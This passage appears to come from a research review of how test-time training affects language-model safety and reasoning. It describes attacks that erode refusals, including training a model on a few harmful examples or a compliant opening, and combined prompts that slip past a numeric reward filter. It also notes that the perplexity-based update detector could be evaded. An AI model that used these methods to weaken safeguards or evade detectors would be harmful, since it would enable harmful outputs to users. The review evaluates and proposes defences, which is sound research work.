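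The accuracy figures are consistent with an extreme form of this. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct finished two runs at 1.2%, which must mean 16 correct responses out of 1,328, since 15 would round to 1.1% and 17 to 1.3%. The model writes 16 responses to each of the 83 problems, so it would get this score if it gave the same answer every time and that answer was right for one problem. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Khattar and colleagues don't report how often each answer appeared, but it is unlikely that two runs both produced 16 correct responses by chance. The 0.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have the same cause, if its repeated answer was never right, or the model may have stopped giving answers that the program could read.

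A stock answer could win the majority vote on many hard problems because the votes on them are so divided. Suppose the most common of the other answers to a problem gets five votes out of 64. A stock answer that appears six times wins, and the update then makes the model more likely to give it. The same stock answer can win on dozens of problems at once, and each win makes it more likely to win on the others. A correct answer doesn't get this help from other problems, because it is usually wrong for them.

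Training on AMC alone carries the same risk, but all five models improved when nothing was injected. The difference may come from what the program counts as the answer. He and colleagues compared five rewards that can be computed without correct answers and found that they fail in different ways. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, and rewarding responses with high overall probability led to very short ones. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly, which they attributed to it judging final answers instead of individual tokens. But with the injected prompts, the program counts the last token of the response as the answer. Any text with the right ending then earns the reward, whatever comes before it, so majority voting loses the protection that He and colleagues describe. This would explain why even harmless injected prompts encourage stock phrases, but nobody has tested it.

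A low score can also exaggerate how much ability a model has lost. Some of the normal gain from TTRL probably comes from learning to finish a solution and box the answer. Injected prompts never ask for a boxed answer, so training on them could weaken that habit while leaving much of the mathematical skill intact. Khattar and colleagues tested the models only on the AMC problems they had trained on, so it is unclear whether accuracy on other mathematics also fell.

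### Why the Llama models lost more

Neither size nor starting accuracy explains the difference between the families. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had some of the smallest losses. Its starting accuracy was 8.0%, close to the 6.2% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose accuracy collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started two points below the larger Qwen model and lost about 3.5 times as much accuracy with jailbreak prompts.

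In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama models also collapsed sooner than Qwen models when trained on mathematics alone. They measured how long a model lasted by counting the training steps before fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with those that the true answers would give. Among seven models from three families, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues interpret the measure as showing how well a model's confidence matches its correctness at the start of training.

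If that is right, correct answers draw fewer votes in the Llama models, so a stock answer can win more easily. The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so researchers could compute it before running TTRL on mixed data and see whether it predicts the tax. He and colleagues found that small training sets avoid collapse, but that is less reassuring here because they trained a Qwen model only on mathematics. The mixed sets of 133 prompts are also small, but they cover more than one subject.

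### The "safety tax" of deliberate safety training

Khattar and colleagues conclude that a model becomes worse at reasoning as it becomes safer, and cite an earlier finding about ordinary safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version of the data had short, fixed refusals, and the other, from the SafeChain dataset, included longer reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks and the share of harmful responses, both in per cent.

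| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After safety training on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful responses but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and reduced harmful responses much less. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

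The results for two other models are less clear-cut. On the GPQA science questions, SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points without becoming any safer, as its share of harmful responses went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The two taxes also have different definitions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the safety tax as

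T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ are the weights before safety training and θ are the weights after it. The starting point is the original model, whereas the reasoning tax starts from what TTRL would otherwise have achieved. Applied to the 15 results with jailbreak prompts, this formula gives an average loss of only 1.5 points and a loss of zero for every Qwen result. On a common scale, then, the loss under TTRL is much smaller than the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, apart from the few runs in which a Llama model collapsed.

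### Safety training at little or no cost

Later research suggests that the safety tax comes mostly from the training data and method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the safety-training responses hurt reasoning because another model or a person had written them. They had the model they were training, s1.1-7B, restate the responses in its own words, then trained it on those versions. Training on short refusals lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original text, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten text. A second dataset allows a cleaner comparison because the model gave safe responses 98.4% of the time with either version. Its reasoning accuracy was 21.1% with the original text and 42.3% with its own. Rewriting a third dataset recovered only 3.4 percentage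 points, so the origin of the text explains only part of the loss.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) also has models generate their own safety data by steering them towards refusal, and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps the usual refusal data but trains only LoRA weights. The resulting models were about as safe as fully retrained ones and reasoned nearly as well as they had before.

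The TTRL experiments used both remedies, training the models with LoRA and only on text they had written themselves. Most of the Llama models still lost all their gains, so the reasoning tax probably has a different cause from the one Xie and colleagues identified.

Sun and colleagues' method deals with the conflict more directly. They train on safety and reasoning together and compute a gradient for each, g_s and g_r. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, so that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

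g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

This method subtracts the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning. The remaining gradient, g̃_s, is orthogonal to the reasoning gradient, g_r (g̃_s · g_r = 0), so a small step along it leaves reasoning performance approximately unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average across five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In a model twice that size, the benchmark average rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8.

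The smaller model's score on a coding benchmark fell substantially, from 39.8 to 33.7, which the averages do not show. The gradient correction also explains only part of the success. Without it, the same model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 instead of 93.1, a far smaller drop than fine-tuning on short refusals caused in Xie and colleagues' experiment. However, Sun and colleagues could check the mathematics answers against known solutions, whereas TTRL has none from which to compute a reliable reasoning gradient.

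### Whether TTRL trades reasoning for safety

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy whether test-time training made it more or less safe, so the loss can't be explained as a tradeoff for greater safety. Its AMC score fell 13.4 points when JailbreakV-28k prompts made it refuse more, and 14.6 points when ordinary instructions made it refuse less. The combined prompts caused the largest loss and also made the same models more harmful.

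The sizes of the changes don't suggest a trade-off either. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had the greatest fall in attack success rate, 74 points, and one of the smallest losses of accuracy, 1.5 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 14 points of accuracy with the Llama Artifacts prompts, while its attack success rate barely changed. Across all 15 results, greater falls in attack success rate went with smaller losses of accuracy (a correlation of about −0.4), which is the opposite of what a trade-off predicts. Much of this reflects the difference between the two model families, because the Qwen models gave more harmful responses to begin with and also kept more of their accuracy.

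The stock phrases also suggest that excessive caution is not the cause, since an overly cautious model would answer mathematics problems with apologies, and the phrases Khattar and colleagues describe imitate solutions. Their data fit a simpler account, in which the injected prompts produce unreliable labels and training on those labels disrupts the model's other abilities. The effect on refusals would then depend on which responses become the labels. Researchers could test this by injecting 50 multiple-choice questions on an unrelated subject such as history, whose answers the program can count correctly. If accuracy on AMC did not fall, the unreliable labels would be the likely cause. If it fell as far as before, the cause would be the mixing of subjects itself.

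## Updating the weights on a single request

In TTRL, a model trains for hundreds of steps on a set of prompts and keeps the changes throughout the run. Antonelli and colleagues studied a much shorter form of test-time training, in which a model takes one to ten gradient steps before answering a single request, then reverts to its original weights. Training on the request alone weakened refusals in some of the smaller models and hardly affected the larger ones. When the user also supplied text for the model to learn from, all seven models gave at least one harmful response in ten to most of the harmful requests.

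### Who supplies the training text

In all three of the settings they tested, the update makes a piece of text more likely, using the same −log p loss as ordinary training. The settings differ in where that text comes from:

- The model trains on the request alone. It learns to predict the words of the request a little better, then answers it.
- The user supplies a few examples, each pairing some other harmful request with the first words of a compliant reply.
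- The user supplies a desired opening, meaning the first words of a compliant reply to the request that the model is about to answer.

The examples and openings contain no harmful instructions. After training, the model sees only the request, so it has to write the opening and everything after it. This can work because, as *SafeAnchor* notes, safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response.

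Each setting resembles a legitimate use of test-time training. Some methods adapt a model to the user's prompt, and Akyürek and colleagues trained on the example pairs that came with each puzzle. Antonelli and colleagues compare training on the desired opening to TTRL, since both make a particular response more likely. The comparison is loose because the model writes the responses in TTRL, while here the user writes the target. A critic could fairly call this a very small fine-tuning attack.

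The main test used 50 harmful requests. The table gives ASR@10, in per cent, for models trained with LoRA. Each figure after training is the highest of four results, each from a different number of training steps.

| Model | Before training | Request alone | A few examples | Desired opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 26 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemma-7B | 10 | 8 | 96 | 90 |
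| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 2 | 78 | 96 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 8 | 94 | 92 |
| Average | 4 | 17 | 95 | 93 |

### Training on the request alone

The rise from 4% to 17% overstates the effect of any one version of the training, because it uses each model's worst safety result. When every model was trained for the same number of steps, the average was 12.9% after one step, 9.7% after two, 7.4% after five and 5.7% after ten. Picking the highest of four readings would raise the average by two or three points even if the training had no effect.

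Some of the individual changes are still far too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful response to one of the 50 requests before training and to 19 after a single step. Llama-3-8B went from one to 11, and Qwen3-8B from none to eight. On a second benchmark of 100 harmful requests, the average rate of harmful responses across the seven models rose from 4.7% to 19.6% after one step.

Training on the request alone with LoRA raised ASR@10 in only 16 of the 28 combinations of model and number of steps, although an abstract for an earlier workshop version, *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, describes the increase in attack success as consistent. Gemma-7B's rate never rose above its starting value with LoRA, but it reached 18% when training updated all the weights.

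The two largest models barely changed. Llama-3-70B went from two requests to four, and Qwen3-32B stayed at one. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings for these two from smaller models instead of tuning them separately, so the result doesn't establish that size protects a model. The settings could still have a large effect, because they produced very high rates in the same models when the user supplied text.

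No dedicated commercial service for test-time training existed, so the researchers also ran the experiment through Tinker, a general fine-tuning service. Training on the request alone produced no harmful responses there in Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Tinker lets users control fewer training settings, so its updates may have differed from the local ones.

The choice of settings also limits what the positive results mean for ordinary use. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the training for each model and number of steps on the desired-opening attack, then reused those settings when training on the request alone. A company would choose settings that improve answers, and the paper doesn't report whether these settings do. The results also vary widely. On 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs, Qwen3-8B's ASR@10 rose from 19% to 85% after one step but was zero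 with five. Each number of steps had its own settings, so the drop doesn't show that further training restores refusals.

### Whether the act of training is enough

Antonelli and colleagues describe the request-alone results as a loss of safety without any adversarial data. The data was not adversarial in the sense that nobody had reworded the requests to get past refusals, but the requests were harmful, so the model was still training on harmful text. Showing that training itself is enough to cause the loss would require training a model on something harmless and then giving it a harmful request.

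*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. In a simulated chat service, a model answers each message, trains on its text and keeps the weight changes until the conversation ends. The messages move gradually from a harmless question to a harmful request, and the model answers the last one without training on it. The researchers ran the same 100 series of messages with the weights fixed, and again with the model answering the original messages but training on other texts. The averages below cover four models with roughly four to eight billion weights.

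| Text used for training | Average ASR@10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 43.8 |
| The user's own messages | 66.0 |
| Harmless questions on the same topic | 43.5 |
| Harmful messages on another topic | 48.3 |
| Harmless instructions on another topic | 43.5 |

Training on the user's messages added 22 points, while training on harmless substitute texts added nothing on average. With the substitutes, individual models moved up or down by as much as 11 points. Still, if gradient steps alone eroded refusals, all four kinds of text should have raised the average.

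These results may also help explain why ordinary instructions made models more compliant in TTRL. Feng and colleagues took their harmless instructions on other topics from Alpaca, a dataset much like the one Khattar and colleagues used, but these instructions had no effect on average. A major difference is that Feng and colleagues trained only on the text of the instructions, whereas TTRL trains a model on its own replies. That fits the suspicion that training on compliant replies caused the increase, though the two experiments also differ in length and many other ways.

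*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* found that the gradients for a question and its matching answer mostly point in broadly the same direction, so training on the question also tends to make the answer more likely. The method is designed to do this for ordinary questions, but the finding suggests a risk when the question is harmful, because the matching answer is the response the model should withhold.

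This account predicts a narrow effect, which Feng and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. They loaded the weights from the end of each conversation and gave the model harmful requests with no preceding conversation. The model complied with 8% of requests from the same conversation and 2.1% of requests from other conversations, compared with 1% for the original weights.

In another variation, the user sent the final harmful request at every turn, which comes closest to training on the request alone. ASR@10 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 4% with fixed weights and 26% with updates. For the other three models, it changed by two percentage points or less. Two of those were Qwen models, the family in which Antonelli and colleagues saw some of their largest rises. Those rises came mainly after one step, though, while there were up to 11 steps with the repeated requests. Training on a harmful request can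 weaken refusals, but which models it affects seems to depend heavily on the details of the update.

### Supplied examples, in the prompt and in the weights

With supplied text, choosing the worst step for each model hardly matters. Training on a few examples gave an average ASR@10 of 94.9% when all seven models used the same number of steps, and 95.1% at each model's worst step. ASR@10 requires only one harmful response in ten tries, but the models complied often. At each model's highest result, an average of 75% of individual responses were harmful after training on examples, and 74% after training on a desired opening.

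To test whether harmful examples could have this effect just by showing the model what kind of reply the user wants, Antonelli and colleagues put the same examples in the prompt, as earlier turns of a conversation, and left the weights unchanged. Average ASR@10 was 10.9%. Gemma-7B scored 42% and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34%, while the other five models refused every time. The trained models answered without the examples in their prompts, so the difference between 10.9% and their 94.9% must come from the change in the weights.

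The control doesn't show whether the harmful requests or the compliant openings caused the rise. A run that paired harmless requests with equally compliant openings would help, because Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals. If a few of these pairs produced a similar rise, the compliant openings would matter more than the harmful requests.

The examples also increased compliance with requests on other subjects. The researchers sorted the requests into crime, cyberattacks, harassment, misinformation and violence, trained four models on examples from one category at a time and tested them on all five. ASR@10 exceeded 85% for almost all pairs of categories. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on one user's messages barely affected compliance with other requests. The results probably differ because training on a question mainly teaches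 the model about that question's subject, while a compliant opening can begin an answer to almost any request. A single example was often enough to produce a high success rate, although Gemma-7B with LoRA reached only about half the rate it reached with the full set.

Training on examples also made existing jailbreaks more effective, but Antonelli and colleagues exaggerate how quickly. They describe the benefit of adding test-time training to a conventional jailbreak as greatest after one step. That step raised the ASR@10 against Llama-3-8B from 68% to 72%, a gain of two requests out of 50. The rate approached 100% only with more steps, and by then the training also worked without the jailbreak.

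On Tinker, GPT-OSS-120B reached 100% with examples and 98% with a desired opening, so the attack also worked on a large model behind a commercial interface. Results for Qwen3-8B were less predictable. Its ASR@10 with examples was 56% after five steps but only 2% after ten, although it had reached 100% after ten steps on the researchers' own machines. The longer training on Tinker may have broken the model's output, which the researchers would then have counted as safe.

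### Broken text that looks like compliance

Antonelli and colleagues found several forms of degenerate output. Some responses gave the desired opening and stopped, while others repeated one word for hundreds of tokens, copied the prompt or listed empty numbered steps. Many of these responses began like a compliant reply, as a successful jailbreak does.

They collected 50 such outputs and gave them to their judge, which classified all 50 as harmful, although none contained harmful content. Adding them to the 300 human-labelled responses cut the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%.

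The paper says elsewhere that standard judges overestimate the attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points, but this test measured a 13-point loss of accuracy on a set deliberately built with one degenerate response in seven. With 100 degenerate responses instead of 50, and the same error rate on them, accuracy would have fallen by 23 points. How much a real attack success rate is inflated depends on how often training breaks the model, which the paper doesn't report.

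The remedy is a validity check, which tests whether a response is a real answer before it is judged for harm. A refusal passes because it is coherent text. One version applies fixed rules, looking for repeated strings, copied prompts, a small vocabulary and very long words. It caught 45 of the 50 degenerate outputs and missed five that were neatly formatted but had unfilled placeholders instead of content. A second version, in which a language model reads the response, caught all 50.

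The language model checker was too strict at first. The benchmark cuts responses off after 150 tokens, and the checker treated some genuine harmful answers as broken because they stopped mid-sentence, which raised the number of missed harmful responses from six to 26. After the researchers told the checker to expect cut-off text, misses fell back to six and accuracy on the enlarged set was 92.3%. They did not test the check on a separate collection of degenerate outputs, so it may do less well on kinds of broken text they hadn't seen.

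All the attack success rates from Antonelli and colleagues count only responses that passed the check and were then judged harmful, so the 95% and 93% are not simply the result of gibberish. But the check doesn't correct the judge's mistakes on coherent text, and other research suggests these can be serious. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. This is a harsh test, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, which leaves out the obvious refusals. Judges can also miss harmful responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general chat models used as judges identified between 6% and 65% of the responses that people considered harmful.

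False alarms matter most for small effects measured with ASR@10, because the judge can wrongly flag any of the ten sampled responses. If a model refused every request and the judge wrongly flagged each response with an independent probability of 1.9%, ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.981¹⁰, or about 17%, which matches the figure for training on the request alone. False alarms are unlikely to explain that result, because the plain attack success rate at each model's worst step averaged 8%, far more than 1.9%, and was 17.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. But they could easily explain a rise in ASR@10 from 4% to 8%, as in Llama-3-70B.

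### Refusals of harmless requests

If training makes a model more compliant in general, it should also refuse fewer harmless requests. Antonelli and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as the chemistry of household products. They report that refusals fell consistently with more training in every model, especially with supplied examples or openings, and conclude that the models became more compliant in general.

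Their examples fit this conclusion. After training on a few examples, the refusal rate fell from 12.8% to 0.1% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.0% to 7.6% in Llama-3-8B. But the full results are much more mixed. Across all models, numbers of steps and types of training, the refusal rate was higher than before training in 60 of 144 cases:

| Training text | Cases | Refusals rose above the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
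| Request alone | 48 | 13 |
| A few examples | 48 | 17 |
| Desired opening | 48 | 30 |

Many of the increases are large. With a desired opening, Gemma-7B's refusal rate rose from 13.1% to 75.5% in one case, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 30.0% to 70.9% in another. The claim holds for part of the data, since refusals fell to almost nothing in several models after more steps, but refusals rose in most cases with the desired opening.

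After one step on a few examples with LoRA, Qwen3-8B refused in 61% of its responses to the harmless questions, up from 12.8%, while 50% of its responses to the matching harmful requests were harmful, up from zero. Taken at face value, these rates mean the model became more willing to answer harmful requests and less willing to answer harmless ones.

Broken output may explain some of this. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, classified each response as a refusal or not. It could have counted a response that repeats the question or stops after its opening as a refusal, since neither helps the user. The researchers describe the validity check only for attack success rates. Running it on the harmless responses too would separate real refusals from broken text. Without that check, the results don't establish that these models became more compliant overall.

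### The same models, pushed in opposite directions

Both main safety studies used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When Khattar and colleagues mixed WildJailbreak prompts into TTRL, the attack success rate fell from 3% to zero for Llama and from 36% to 2% for Qwen. When Antonelli and colleagues trained these models on a few harmful examples, the plain attack success rate rose from 0.4% to 77% for Llama and from 2.4% to 87% for Qwen. The studies used different prompts and judges, but those differences are not enough to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

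The difference follows from what each update can reinforce. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by complying with probability p or by refusing with probability 1 − p, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of complying. The loss for a supplied compliant opening is −ln p, and its slope is

d(−ln p)/dz = −(1 − p)

A gradient step on z therefore raises it by η(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model complies. This means that training on the supplied text raises z most when the model is most likely to refuse. The increase is 0.98η if the model complies 2% of the time, but only 0.02η if it complies 98% of the time.

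When a majority vote selects refusal, each update instead makes the model less likely to comply. The vote can select compliance only if the model already produces some compliant responses.

Supplied text can also push a model towards refusing, as when Guo and colleagues repaired a damaged model with a few examples of refusals. The text therefore determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse, while the model's existing behaviour mainly affects how many training steps the change takes. Before training, none of Qwen3-8B's 500 responses to the 50 harmful requests was judged harmful, so a vote among them would have had no compliance to amplify. After training on a few examples, it gave a harmful response to every request within ten tries.

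## Filters, detectors and other defences

A provider whose model trains on users' prompts can control what it trains on, limit how far each update moves the weights, or check the new weights before using them. Researchers have tested two of the defences below against harmful prompts in test-time training: a rule that withholds the reward, and a detector that looks for suspicious updates. The rule fails against combined prompts, and the detector's designers expect an informed attacker to get past it. The other defences come mostly from research on mathematical accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning or models with fixed weights, so how well they would protect refusals during test-time training has to be inferred.

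### Withholding the reward

Every AMC problem has a numerical answer, so a program can recognise many injected prompts by the labels they produce. Khattar and colleagues changed the reward so that when the most common label isn't a number, every response to the prompt gets zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with plain JailbreakV-28k prompts, the filter removed the loss in reasoning performance (the "reasoning tax"), but it also removed the improvement in refusals. A provider that wanted to keep that improvement would have to train for it separately.

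The filter failed on both Qwen models with combined prompts, which attach a harmful request to a mathematics question. The winning label for these prompts is usually a number, so the filter allows the reward.

Plain prompts could also get past the filter, because the program checks only the label, and a reply to a jailbreak or an ordinary instruction may happen to end in a number. The rule suits only tasks with numerical answers. The published results cover one success and two failures, all in Qwen models with at most 1.5 billion weights. The Llama models, whose accuracy fell far more with injected prompts, would be a harder test.

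### Screening with a safety classifier

A more direct defence is a safety classifier that reads each prompt and keeps harmful ones out of the training data. The model can still answer a rejected prompt with its existing weights, so wrongly rejecting a prompt loses the provider a little training data and barely affects the user. Neither Khattar and colleagues nor Antonelli and colleagues report testing such a classifier on prompts. Khattar and colleagues used a suitable one, Llama Guard 3, but only to judge responses.

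The results still give some idea of what a classifier could do. A combined prompt contains the whole jailbreak, which a classifier could detect, whereas the numeric filter checks only a number. If a classifier caught 45 of 50 plain jailbreak prompts, five would remain, and small numbers of plain jailbreak prompts changed refusals less than large numbers did. There is no similar comparison for combined prompts, so the harm from missing a few is unknown.

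Even a perfect classifier would let through the 50 ordinary instructions that made all five models more compliant, because none of them is harmful. The numeric filter would probably block most of them. A provider that trains only on mathematics could therefore use both checks, since each covers a weakness of the other.

The provider could also screen the responses with a classifier and give no reward to harmful ones. If ten of 32 responses to a combined prompt complied with the harmful request and gave the winning number, and the classifier recognised all ten, they would earn nothing. A response that refused the harmful request and gave the same number would still earn the reward, so the model would learn to separate the two requests. If there were no such response, all the rewards would be zero and the model would not change.

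This makes the classifier's mistakes more serious, because hundreds of training steps would reward any kind of harmful response that it overlooks. False alarms matter too. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that a moderation classifier may give a refusal a high harm score if the refusal repeats the request. Training with that classifier could discourage good refusals.

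### Detecting a harmful update

Antonelli and colleagues' detector ignores the user's data and looks at what training did to the model. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A model's perplexity on a text falls as it gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. The perplexity is 10 if every token gets a probability of 0.1, and 2 if every token gets 0.5. An update that makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests should therefore lower its perplexity on the openings of compliant replies to those requests.

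The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with such an opening, and measures the perplexity of every opening before and after the update. It then computes

d = (average fall in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the falls)

This is a version of Cohen's d, a statistic that expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. If perplexity falls by six on average and the falls have a standard deviation of eight, d is 0.75. A modest fall on nearly every question therefore gives a higher d than a huge fall on a few. The provider flags the update if d exceeds a threshold chosen for that model. The thresholds ranged from 0.56 for Llama-3-8B to 0.91 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the provider would flag an update with a d of 0.75 for the first model but not the second.

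To test the detector, the researchers trained four models on supplied examples, some harmful and some harmless. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and a set of mathematics problems. The researchers used half of the resulting updates to set the thresholds and the other half to measure performance. The detector caught every harmful update and raised false alarms on at most 2% of the harmless ones, with none for two of the models.

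These are good results from a small test. Each model had about 50 harmful and 50 harmless updates in the second half, so a 2% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. A detector that misses one harmful update in 20 on average would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time. In a large service, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million updates.

The test also assumes that an update is harmless if its data are harmless. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals considerably. If any of the Alpaca updates did so here, flagging them would have been wrongly counted as a false positive. Comparing d with how often each updated model complied with harmful requests would show whether the detector finds unsafe models or only unsafe data.

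Antonelli and colleagues tested only updates on supplied examples, and such updates tend to increase compliance with many kinds of request. Training on a single harmful request may be harder to detect. Feng and colleagues found that training on one user's messages mostly affected requests from the same conversation, and a change that narrow might hardly show up in 100 unrelated questions. In TTRL, changes accumulate over steps that may each be small, so the provider would need to compare the current weights with the original ones.

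The check reads only the old and new weights, so the provider doesn't have to inspect what the user submitted. It can run before the model answers, which lets the provider discard the update first. Antonelli and colleagues call it lightweight, but measuring perplexity on the whole private set could take more computation than a brief update on a few short examples.

They also warn that the detector depends on secrecy. An attacker who knew or guessed the private questions, or who designed the training with such a check in mind, could probably evade it. They present the detector as a first step and leave tests against informed attackers to later work.

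### Steadier rewards

Wang and colleagues try to make majority voting itself more reliable by reducing the influence of votes that could easily have gone another way. Their method replaces GRPO with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses. In each pair, the model learns to prefer the response with the majority answer over one with a different answer.

Let ν be the probability that the current model assigns to the winner being the better response, judged by how its preferences have shifted from a reference copy. Each pair gets a weight

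w ∝ ν^(1/β), where β = β₀κ

Here κ is the share of responses that gave the majority answer, and β₀ is a constant. The pair's influence on the update is proportional to w(1 − ν), so a pair on which the model already agrees with the vote has little effect. When the majority is weak, β is small, and most of the weight goes to such pairs.

Suppose a prompt has two pairs, with ν equal to 0.8 and 0.4, and β₀ is 1. With equal weights, their average influence would be 0.40. The average would fall to 0.28 if half the responses gave the majority answer, and to 0.22 if only a quarter did. Weak majorities therefore produce smaller updates, the opposite of what happens under GRPO.

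The reference copy is the model as it was at the start of the update. On the first gradient step the model and the copy are identical, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and all the weights are equal. The method can make a difference only from the second step.

Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives, including plain TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Their figures show that it was better in 18 of these and tied in four, while every method collapsed in the other two. The largest gains came where plain TTRL had lowered accuracy. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, plain TTRL cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 10.9%, while the new method raised it to 45.3%, about six points above its starting accuracy. On AMC, the same model did slightly worse with the new method than with plain TTRL.

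The method also caches the responses to a problem when they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, the model trains on the cached responses and ignores the new vote. Removing the cache lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. With a jailbreak prompt, the cache would preserve whichever behaviour became unanimous first. That would help if the model always refused the prompt at the start, but it could also preserve a harmful response.

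Yu and colleagues instead leave out the answers most likely to get the wrong reward. Their program keeps a fixed number of responses to each problem. Up to half have the majority answer, and the rest have the rarest answers. Majority responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however strong the agreement. After this training, the model writes 128 more responses to each problem, and the researchers fine-tune it on a selection of those that match the new majority. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, in per cent.

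| Model | Before training | Plain TTRL | New method without final fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.5 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

The biggest improvement, seven points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, came mostly from the final fine-tuning. That stage trains the model further on the current majority answers without removing errors from the vote, so it would strengthen a harmful majority just as well.

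Neither paper tests safety, and Yu and colleagues' selection rule could either help or harm safety on jailbreak prompts. Suppose the program keeps 32 of 64 responses to a combined prompt. If 20 responses comply and give the same number, 12 refuse with the same stock ending, and 32 comply but give scattered numbers, the program keeps 16 of the first group and 16 of the last. All the kept responses comply, so their advantages cancel and the update doesn't favour compliance over refusal. But if 40 responses comply with the same number and 24 refusals all end differently, the program keeps 16 compliant responses and 16 refusals. The update then pushes the model directly from refusing towards complying.

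Both methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability, so neither can distinguish a large harmful majority from a good one. If 60 of 64 responses comply with a dangerous request and get the same label, κ is 0.94, and Wang and colleagues' method treats the vote as highly reliable. A safety classifier could provide the missing check because it evaluates the content of a response rather than how often its label appears.

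### Limiting what an update may change

A provider could also accept that some updates will be bad and limit the damage they can do. The most common way is to add a KL penalty. Khattar and colleagues' TTRL runs didn't use one, so they don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the rise in compliance or the reasoning tax.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is discouraging. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the training stages and three random seeds.

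| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a KL penalty | Random selection of examples | Moderate gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.2 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The KL penalty made almost no difference. Selecting training examples by gradient size worked much better. The method computes how strongly each example would change the weights and keeps the 20% of each batch closest to the median, which excludes the examples with the largest gradients. Random selection helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come just from training on less data. Scaling down large gradients without removing the examples barely helped, leaving the Qwen2.5 model's rate at 31.2%. The rates varied widely between stages, especially for Llama, but the methods ranked similarly on a second safety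 benchmark. Computing the gradients added 51% overhead to training.

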